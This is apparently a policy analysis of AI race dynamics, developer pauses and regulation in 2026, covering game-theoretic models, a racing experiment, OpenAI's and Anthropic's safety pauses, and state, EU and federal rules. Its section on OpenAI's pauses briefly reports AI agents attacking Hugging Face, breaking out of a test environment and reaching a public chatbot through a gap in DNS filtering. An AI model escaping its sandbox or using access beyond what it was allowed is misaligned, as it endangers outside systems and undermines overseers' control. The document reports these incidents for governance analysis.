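Anthropic's other statements fit this reading. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported pausing AI development only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same conditions. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will not slow down alone.

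Critics see this as reckless. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing towards recursive self-improvement. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, among the signatories. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while privately telling potential investors that self-improving AI was the company's competitive advantage.

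If Mowshowitz's reading is right, Anthropic publicly made much the same case to investors. In the 10 November filing, it proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $56 billion to $63 billion before costs. A promise to stop whenever a rival was careless would have been difficult to explain to the buyers of those shares. Anthropic's argument about collective action could still be right, but this financial interest means that its judgement about whether it has a lead, or whether its rivals are careful, needs checking by someone who won't lose money if the answer is yes.

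## Does one developer's restraint influence its rivals or only set it back?

Anthropic defended dropping its promise to pause by arguing that if one developer stops alone, it falls behind while the least careful developers set the pace. Race models support this argument under some assumptions and contradict it under others. In practice, rivals have copied written safety policies, but there is no clear sign that OpenAI's pauses in 2026 led a competitor to slow down.

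### Why safety falls as rivals draw level

In the basic race model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

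A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It accepts second place only if

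s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore stay ahead only with a safety level of at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the probability rises to 90%, and if the teams are level, neither takes any precautions. If enmity falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3.

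Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if everyone knows every team's. With five teams, the risk is at least 60% in all three cases.

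They looked only for equilibria, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. But their assumptions imply what would happen if the leader committed to more safety than its lead allowed. This example has two teams, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1.

| Leader's safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | Rival | Just under 0.2 | 80% |
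| 1 | Rival | Just under 0.7 | 30% |

A developer that becomes slightly more cautious loses the race and increases the danger. If it becomes much more cautious, it still loses, but the outcome is much safer because its rival can win without cutting many corners. This safety benefit depends on there being only one rival. If the leader gave up first place to two rivals who were level with each other, they would compete until neither took any precautions, and disaster would be almost certain.

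The model leaves out much of what AI companies do. It assumes that each team chooses once and cannot react to the others, and that only the first AI matters. Real developers release several AI systems a year and watch each other closely, and a company in second place can still cause a disaster.

### When rivals respond by slowing down

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, but leaves less for safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of those resources go to speed. In a large enough market, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because quitting would give up their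 chance of winning without protecting them from a catastrophe.

In theory, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. But a policy that a company can rewrite at any time is weak evidence of future caution.

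Rivals do not slow down in every model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a condition for how they react when one of N otherwise equal laboratories holds back slightly. The winner gets a commercial prize Π, and every laboratory also has a value B that it keeps whoever wins, provided there is no catastrophe. The others slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. When one laboratory holds back, each rival becomes more likely to win. It then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with three or more laboratories, each extra month of lead also improves its odds by more than before, which is a reason to hurry. With two laboratories the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B, and with five, more than 15 times. A careful developer with many close competitors therefore has less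 reason to expect them to follow.

The same paper also shows why a promise by all the laboratories to slow down would be hard to keep. In its main scenario, with three laboratories, one that is racing accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the paper's measure of cumulative danger by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint profits, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference arises because a laboratory that delays alone is less likely to win the prize, while a common delay leaves everyone's chances unchanged. The scenario is invented, and the strength of the contest was set to reproduce an assumed racing speed.

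In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Both firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single "effective hazard", the constant risk that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual risk does.

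| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety, but not racing |

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. When two firms are level, both would prefer to keep pace with safety, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. A leader that slows until a racing rival catches up, and then races again, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, so racing is the better choice. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the leader's restraint could instead lead to a permanently safe pace.

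The leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do and on how dangerous racing is, since greater danger favours restraint. In the model, both firms already know how great the danger is. But real companies disagree about it, so a careful developer might influence its rivals more by publishing evidence of danger than by slowing down.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that can develop a system internally for months can build a larger lead before its rival sees the system and retaliates. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, but the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned. Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide because AI companies make repeated decisions and can react to each other.

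### An experiment with people racing in pairs

In all these models, decision-makers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a simplified race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to play a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

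In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earned more right away, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but players did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

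Unsafe moves put only the player who made them at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, for example, someone who played unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants often played unsafe even in the 90% group. The researchers also expected people who were more willing to take risks in a separate task to make more unsafe moves, but the data did not support this. They added the 10% group later.

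When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people tended to match their rivals. For a participant who had just played safe and was level in the race, a rival's unsafe move predicted about 83% higher odds of an unsafe move in the next round (coefficient 0.607). Someone with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a rival's safe move would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe one. People who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

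The evidence that falling behind led to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about 34%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an otherwise identical analysis that left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). For participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly in the opposite direction.

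The researchers found these patterns after their main predictions failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. The patterns also do not establish cause and effect, since each move depended on everything both players had done before. And the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition, because every participant had a rival.

Applying these results to AI companies requires further assumptions. Reckless players endangered only their own earnings, while a reckless developer also endangers its rivals and the public, so it bears less of the risk it creates. Participants also saw their rival's last move and accumulated risk, but AI companies know much less about each other's precautions. On the other hand, companies have boards, regulators and reputations to consider. The experiment modestly supports the idea that people match a competitor's standards.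 This could work in either direction, since participants were also more likely to switch to a safe move after their rival had made one.

### Did Anthropic's example spread?

The best evidence that companies imitate good examples is the spread of safety policies since Anthropic published its first one in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework the same year. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Many of these policies, like Anthropic's, tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds.

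It is harder to tell how much of this was imitation. Companies were responding to the same technology and the same public concerns. Some jurisdictions have also begun to turn these practices into law, so a company may publish a policy because it has to, not because a competitor did. OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act and uses legal thresholds for computing power. It keeps its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

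Publishing a policy also sets a company back much less than delaying a model, and several companies weakened their policies in revisions. After OpenAI rewrote its policy in April 2025, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for particular tasks. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was glad overall that it had updated the framework, Fortune (2025) reported. Other critics objected that the framework no longer treated persuasion as one of the main dangers.

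Weaker commitments may also spread by example. Anthropic broadened its exception for cases where rivals are careless in October 2024, and OpenAI added a competitor clause six months later. The timing does not prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, but if Anthropic's example explains the spread of safety policies, it could also explain this change.

At least one safety commitment held even when keeping it slowed development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development, not just before release, if a model reached the "Critical" threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that threshold for cyberattacks. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, Axios reported at the time. If Anthropic's first policy helped persuade OpenAI to write the framework, that policy may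 have contributed to this slowdown three years later.

Eleven days after that announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which was written when the dangers were still theoretical. The rewrite could strengthen or weaken the policy. OpenAI had already begun to require stronger evidence throughout training that its models behaved as intended, which it said went beyond the existing framework.

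### Does caution pay for itself?

Being careful does not set a company back if its reputation for safety wins it enough customers, staff and investment. Rivals would then have a commercial reason to be careful too.

Pausing may help a developer keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former head of its mission alignment team. Their departures do not show that a pause would have kept them, but replacing experienced researchers is expensive, so a pause that retained some would offset part of its own cost.

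Investors disagree about the value of caution. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that some Anthropic investors wanted Dario Amodei to tone down the warnings about AI, while another considered them credible. Anthropic's reputation for safety did not prevent it from planning to sell more than $50 billion of shares, but the size of the sale does not show how much of the company's value came from that reputation.

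Anthropic's success cannot settle the question, because customers also choose its models for their abilities and price. Suppose a careful company's revenue grows from $10 billion to $30 billion in a year while a less careful rival's grows from $20 billion to $40 billion. These figures don't show whether caution helped the careful company. Caution cost it $5 billion if its better coding model would have brought in $35 billion without the safety restrictions, but may have paid for itself if customers' trust accounted for $5 billion of the $30 billion.

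Success may also make caution possible, because a company with a popular product can survive losing some customers, while a struggling one may not. A comparison of today's leading developers leaves out any careful company that fell behind or closed.

Customers' responses to a particular restriction are more informative. Anthropic's 30-day data rule, a safety measure, led Microsoft to limit its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 but not of older Claude models. All these models came from Anthropic, so the company's general reputation cannot explain the difference.

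That result applies to a measure that conflicted with customers' privacy obligations. Customers have less reason to object to safeguards they do not notice or pay for, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its own research. Competitors are also more likely to copy measures that are cheap or profitable, but these are the measures they would be most likely to adopt without another developer's example.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

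OpenAI's pauses were a rare chance to see what happens when a leading developer slows down and its rivals don't. The first came after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to execute code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

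On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. Much of the other work on Astra was also waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research due to move first.

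OpenAI reported that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for lost revenue or the length of the delays. Besides pausing, the company had to rebuild research systems and pay for more monitoring. Much of this spending would probably have been necessary even without a pause, because its models had broken out of a test environment.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. It did not change that position when OpenAI made its announcement.

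A second pause came in September. On the 20th, during a training task, an OpenAI agent that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot. It used a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

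The incident shows how one false assumption can undermine a safety case. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to do so, and that assumption held. An alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

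OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It planned a new run with more measures to keep the model to its task, rather than restarting the affected one. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers continued as normal, so the company did not have to turn customers away.

Anthropic slowed some of its own work in this period after its models reached real outside systems during security tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training. 北京商报 describes these steps as a response to Anthropic's own incidents, not to OpenAI's pause. Two companies that find similar problems may take similar precautions without influencing each other.

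Political support was limited too. President Trump told reporters in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Industry leaders were more receptive. That month Amodei called for AI capabilities development to slow down, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival AI companies, voiced support. OpenAI's August pause may have made it easier to voice such views, but supporting a general slowdown does not commit a company to stopping first. OpenAI has also proposed working with other developers on common standards.

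The pauses were too short to test the most serious objection to restraint, that a careful developer will fall far behind. Together they lasted 25 days. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a company that makes no progress for that long falls behind by a factor of about 1.16. OpenAI probably lost less because some of its work continued, although the longer hold on its largest run could have added to the loss.

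They were also a weak test of whether commitment makes rivals slow down. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner saw the August pause as a possible guide for other companies, and argued that they should pace themselves by taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not by waiting for a fixed period. OpenAI said in September that it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. But OpenAI alone decided when those safeguards were good enough. Competitors could reasonably expect it to return to full speed within weeks, so they had little reason to change their own plans.

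## Can regulation or agreement remove the penalty for caution?

Regulation can remove most of the penalty for caution among the developers it binds, but only for the precautions it requires. As of December 2026, no law did this. American state laws mainly require companies to publish what they do, the EU's rules let each company set much of its own standard, and Congress has passed none of the stronger bills before it.

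### How a common rule changes the break-even condition

Turning users away lowers total harm only if the displacement rate s is below a/b, where a and b are the harm per unit of use at the careful developer and at the rival. A rule makes this condition easier to meet if it requires rivals to improve their safeguards, which lowers b, or to turn away the same users, which lowers s because those users have fewer places to go.

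In the earlier accident example, a company turned away users who would have caused 100 units of harm. 60% of their use moved to rivals, where it caused twice as much harm per unit of use, so the total rose to 120. The table shows how that total changes if a rule covers some of the rivals. Under the safeguards rule, covered rivals must become as safe as the careful company. Under the refusal rule, they must also turn these users away, and 60% of the use they refuse moves to developers outside the rule.

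| Displaced use that first reaches a covered rival | Total harm, safeguards rule | Total harm, refusal rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 |
| 50% | 90 | 96 |
| 80% | 72 | 82 |
| All, with no developer outside the rule | 60 | 0 |

The careful company's refusal starts to lower total harm once a third of the displaced use goes to covered rivals under the safeguards rule, or 42% under the refusal rule. Universal refusal would be far better than universal safeguards, but the refusal rule does slightly worse as long as any provider remains outside it, because it sends people to the most dangerous providers.

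A developer that ignores the rule counts as outside it for this purpose, even if the law applies to it, as XVideos and XNXX did when they ignored the American age-check laws.

The table covers only the users whom one careful company turned away. A rule also protects the rivals' existing customers, who are usually a much larger group. If a rival has 1,000 units of use and the rule halves its harm per unit from 2a to a, that prevents 1,000 units of harm, compared with at most 60 in the safeguards column. Some of these customers may dislike the new safeguards and leave for a developer the rule doesn't cover. If that developer causes 3a per unit, the rule still lowers total harm as long as fewer than half of the rival's customers leave.

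A legal minimum for safeguards reduces the careful company's commercial disadvantage, but does not remove it if the company does more than the law requires. Suppose the company uses 10% of its computing power on safeguards and its rivals use 2%. A law that requires 6% would cut the gap from eight percentage points to four.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must meet the Act's requirements some other way. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine violators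 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code sets a minimum standard that each company partly defines for itself. A signatory defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, but it may develop or release a model only if the model's risks fall within the acceptable levels. It must also include a safety margin in case tests understate the model's abilities, the model later improves, or people get round the safeguards. The Code gives no figure for this margin, so a company could argue for a narrow one, but it would have to justify its choice to the EU's AI Office.

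This test concerns the risks from the company's own model, which leaves little room to argue that a rival's model is worse. The Code does allow a comparison when a company wants to do less testing or skip some outside evaluation. Its model must be similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. The reference model's own risks must be acceptable, and the company must know enough about how that model was built and protected. In practice it will usually be one of the company's own earlier models. As with the French rule for trams, a company cannot pick a careless rival as its standard.

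The other comparison is with open models, and it does let a rival's conduct reduce a developer's duties. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment, which is meant to prevent theft of the weights, if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This makes sense for theft, since nobody gains much by stealing a model worse than one they can download. But it means that a rival can end the duty to secure less capable models by publishing better weights. At the lags between closed and open models measured in 2026, a closed model could lose its protection within a year of release. A comparison of general ability could also miss a gap in one dangerous skill, like the one between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 in building attacks.

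OpenAI's documents suggest that the Code can restore a precaution that a company has dropped. The company's voluntary framework stopped treating persuasion as a main danger in 2025. But in a notice introducing its framework for legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Every signatory to the Code must examine these four risks.

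### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

American state laws require less. After a controversy over SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, state legislators shifted from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

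SB 53 sets no minimum level of safeguards. A company could legally weaken its safeguards in response to competitors if its published framework included a clause allowing this. It would break the law if it weakened them in a way its framework did not allow, or lied about them. The law is stricter about what a developer can compare its model to. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same dangerous information, but not a rival's chatbot.

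New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates duties similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. An earlier version would have set a binding minimum standard by banning developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments brought the Act closer to California's law and left it mainly a disclosure law. It also does not stop a company from citing a rival's conduct in its framework.

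Both laws also define a catastrophe narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident. Thousands of separate frauds would not count, even if together they did more damage than one large attack.

Disclosure can still reduce the penalty for caution a little, because customers and investors can see which companies promise less. It also gives other developers some of the evidence they need to judge whether a rival is careful. Its usefulness depends on what officials ask for and check. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California is implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) expects those choices to affect AI policy across the United States and abroad. But disclosure alone does not stop a careless company from taking the users a careful one turns away.

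### Three bills in Congress and two companies' proposals

Stronger federal proposals appeared in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

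On 30 November Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal would have AI laboratories agree on these limits and require them to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

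| Proposal | Who must comply | What triggers a duty | Who checks and enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of advanced models, with duties in the July version depending on their size | Developing or releasing an advanced model | Independent verifiers check, and the government can block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Wanting to release a model | Independent verifiers check, and the government must approve the release |
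| SAFE AI Act | Developers of advanced models | Wanting to use a model internally or release it | Government evaluators work inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Amodei's outline | Developers of the most advanced models | Starting to train or use a model internally, or using it to build the next one | A government agency or testers it licenses, with power to stop training |
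| OpenAI's call | Laboratories that agree to it | Approaching the next agreed level of capability | Nobody named |

The trigger for a legal requirement matters because the leading companies increasingly use their unreleased models to build better ones. A law that requires approval only before release, as the MONITOR Act does, would stop a careless company from selling a dangerous model but not from using it to get further ahead. A careful rival that delayed its internal work would still fall behind. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's outline both cover internal use.

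The SAFE AI Act would go further than the other bills in limiting the race itself. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow or the resources it puts into development, and could require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Companies would then have more reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers, though only if victims could trace the harm to a particular model.

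Timing is the draft's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most measures would start only after 18 months. METR recently estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold over those 18 months, and regulators would be applying standards written for an earlier generation of models.

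The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. It would supplement existing state requirements with outside checks and a power to block models, but a company could still choose most of its own safeguards. *Ripon Advance* lists the duties in the original July version as model cards, risk management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments.

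### What a compulsory wait would change

Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

The difference between the two periods, 14 days and 60 to 90 days, roughly shows how much the fear of rivals limits the company. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, rivals get about 9% ahead of a company that makes no progress for 14 days. After 60 to 90 days, they are ahead by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. The real loss would be smaller, since the company could keep working with its older models. If the law made every company wait, none of those it covered would fall behind the others. Amodei gives the same reason for wanting legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance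 is to mandate it in law."

But Anthropic will accept a delay longer than 14 days on its own. VandeHei and Allen report that it recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. A company may accept a longer delay to solve a particular problem than it would promise for every model.

Amodei would also let a government agency block models that reach a capability threshold without safety and security to match. This was one of two options Amodei suggested in September. The other was a limit on the computing power companies use to make models more capable. Parekh says Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its model safer, while a cap on computing power only slows the company down. With a threshold, a developer that finishes its safeguards early can go ahead early, so preparing for danger gives it a competitive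 advantage.

Thresholds work only if somebody can measure whether a model has crossed them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal from June for explaining how federal law would override state law in much more detail than the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the institutions that would carry out assessments. OpenAI's November call leaves out even more. Parekh notes that it specifies no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. A company that joined such a scheme would have to trust its rivals to comply.

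### Do such rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argues that embedded evaluators and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small developers cannot, and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

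Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A cost of $5 million a year is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $25 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. A law can avoid much of this disparity by applying only to the largest developers, as most of SB 53's duties do, or by requiring less of smaller ones. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July FRONTIER bill, said it covered only a handful of companies.

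Exempting small developers leaves a gap, however. A laboratory that gives away its model weights can have a very capable model but little revenue. If the law exempts it, users turned away by larger companies can go there. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and customise. Legislators could reduce the burden on small firms by basing the exemption on a model's capabilities instead of its developer's revenue. A small laboratory whose model is good at building cyberattacks would then have to report, while a business that adapts a weak model for customer service would not.

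Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race and asks whether the industry should police itself. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's position. Capability thresholds favour the leader less, because it reaches each one first and has to develop safeguards that its rivals can copy while they catch up. Amodei's outline contains both kinds of rule, so its effect on Anthropic's lead is hard to predict.

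A large company can also benefit by keeping the rules weak. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the July FRONTIER bill and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is under existing law. Hashim also feared that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later. This is an opinion from a publication that favours strict rules, but it is compatible with Sacks's objection, because a company can ask for regulation that is expensive for its smaller rivals and barely affects the company itself.

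Whether a weak federal law would do harm depends largely on which state laws it overrides. The FRONTIER Act developed from an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered that draft the best federal framework for AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would have overridden so many state laws. The July FRONTIER bill was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but generally left states to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

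The December bills would leave stronger state laws in force, and Amodei now argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard. Companies would then have to comply with several sets of rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and other countries are coming to broad agreement but still differ on definitions and scope. Those differences can be expensive for a developer, though the strictest large market may set the standard if a company finds it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere.

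### Agreements among companies

An agreement between AI companies could start sooner than a law. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the laboratories to negotiate a shared pacing framework that third parties could verify, without waiting for legislation. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Altman suggested the same month that an agreement with Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis was likely. Oreskovic noted that it was unclear whether the companies would stop some work or only slow it down, and how anyone would monitor them.

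What followed was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

- internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
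- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord requires these checks but sets no standard for the models to meet, so two companies could comply with very different safeguards. It is also voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has led to at least one deadline. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

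On 5 May the government's CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several developers for access to models before release, and an executive order later formalised this kind of review, according to EY. With early access, reviewers can identify a dangerous model in time to stop its release, but a company can leave a voluntary agreement when the results become inconvenient.

### What antitrust law allows

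Antitrust law limits what competitors can agree among themselves. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks much like such a restraint. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. In his essay proposing a slowdown, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

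According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks replied in September that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) is blunter, accusing the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they can "form a cartel". Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, as OpenAI proved by pausing twice. But that company then bears the full competitive penalty for its caution. To avoid the penalty, it needs an agreement with its competitors, and antitrust law restricts such agreements.

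Restrictions on agreements between rivals should be kept partly for safety, because rivals can also agree to be less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that set a common safety standard in private could similarly agree that nobody should exceed it.

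The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. They can usually develop shared tests or exchange information about incidents with little risk, provided they don't use the meetings to coordinate prices or release dates. They can also lobby together for a law, and American courts protect such lobbying even when the law would reduce competition. A joint timetable for training or releasing models is much riskier. Congress could explicitly permit one and have a government agency supervise its terms, which would also let outsiders object to a standard that was too low.

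### How compliance could be checked

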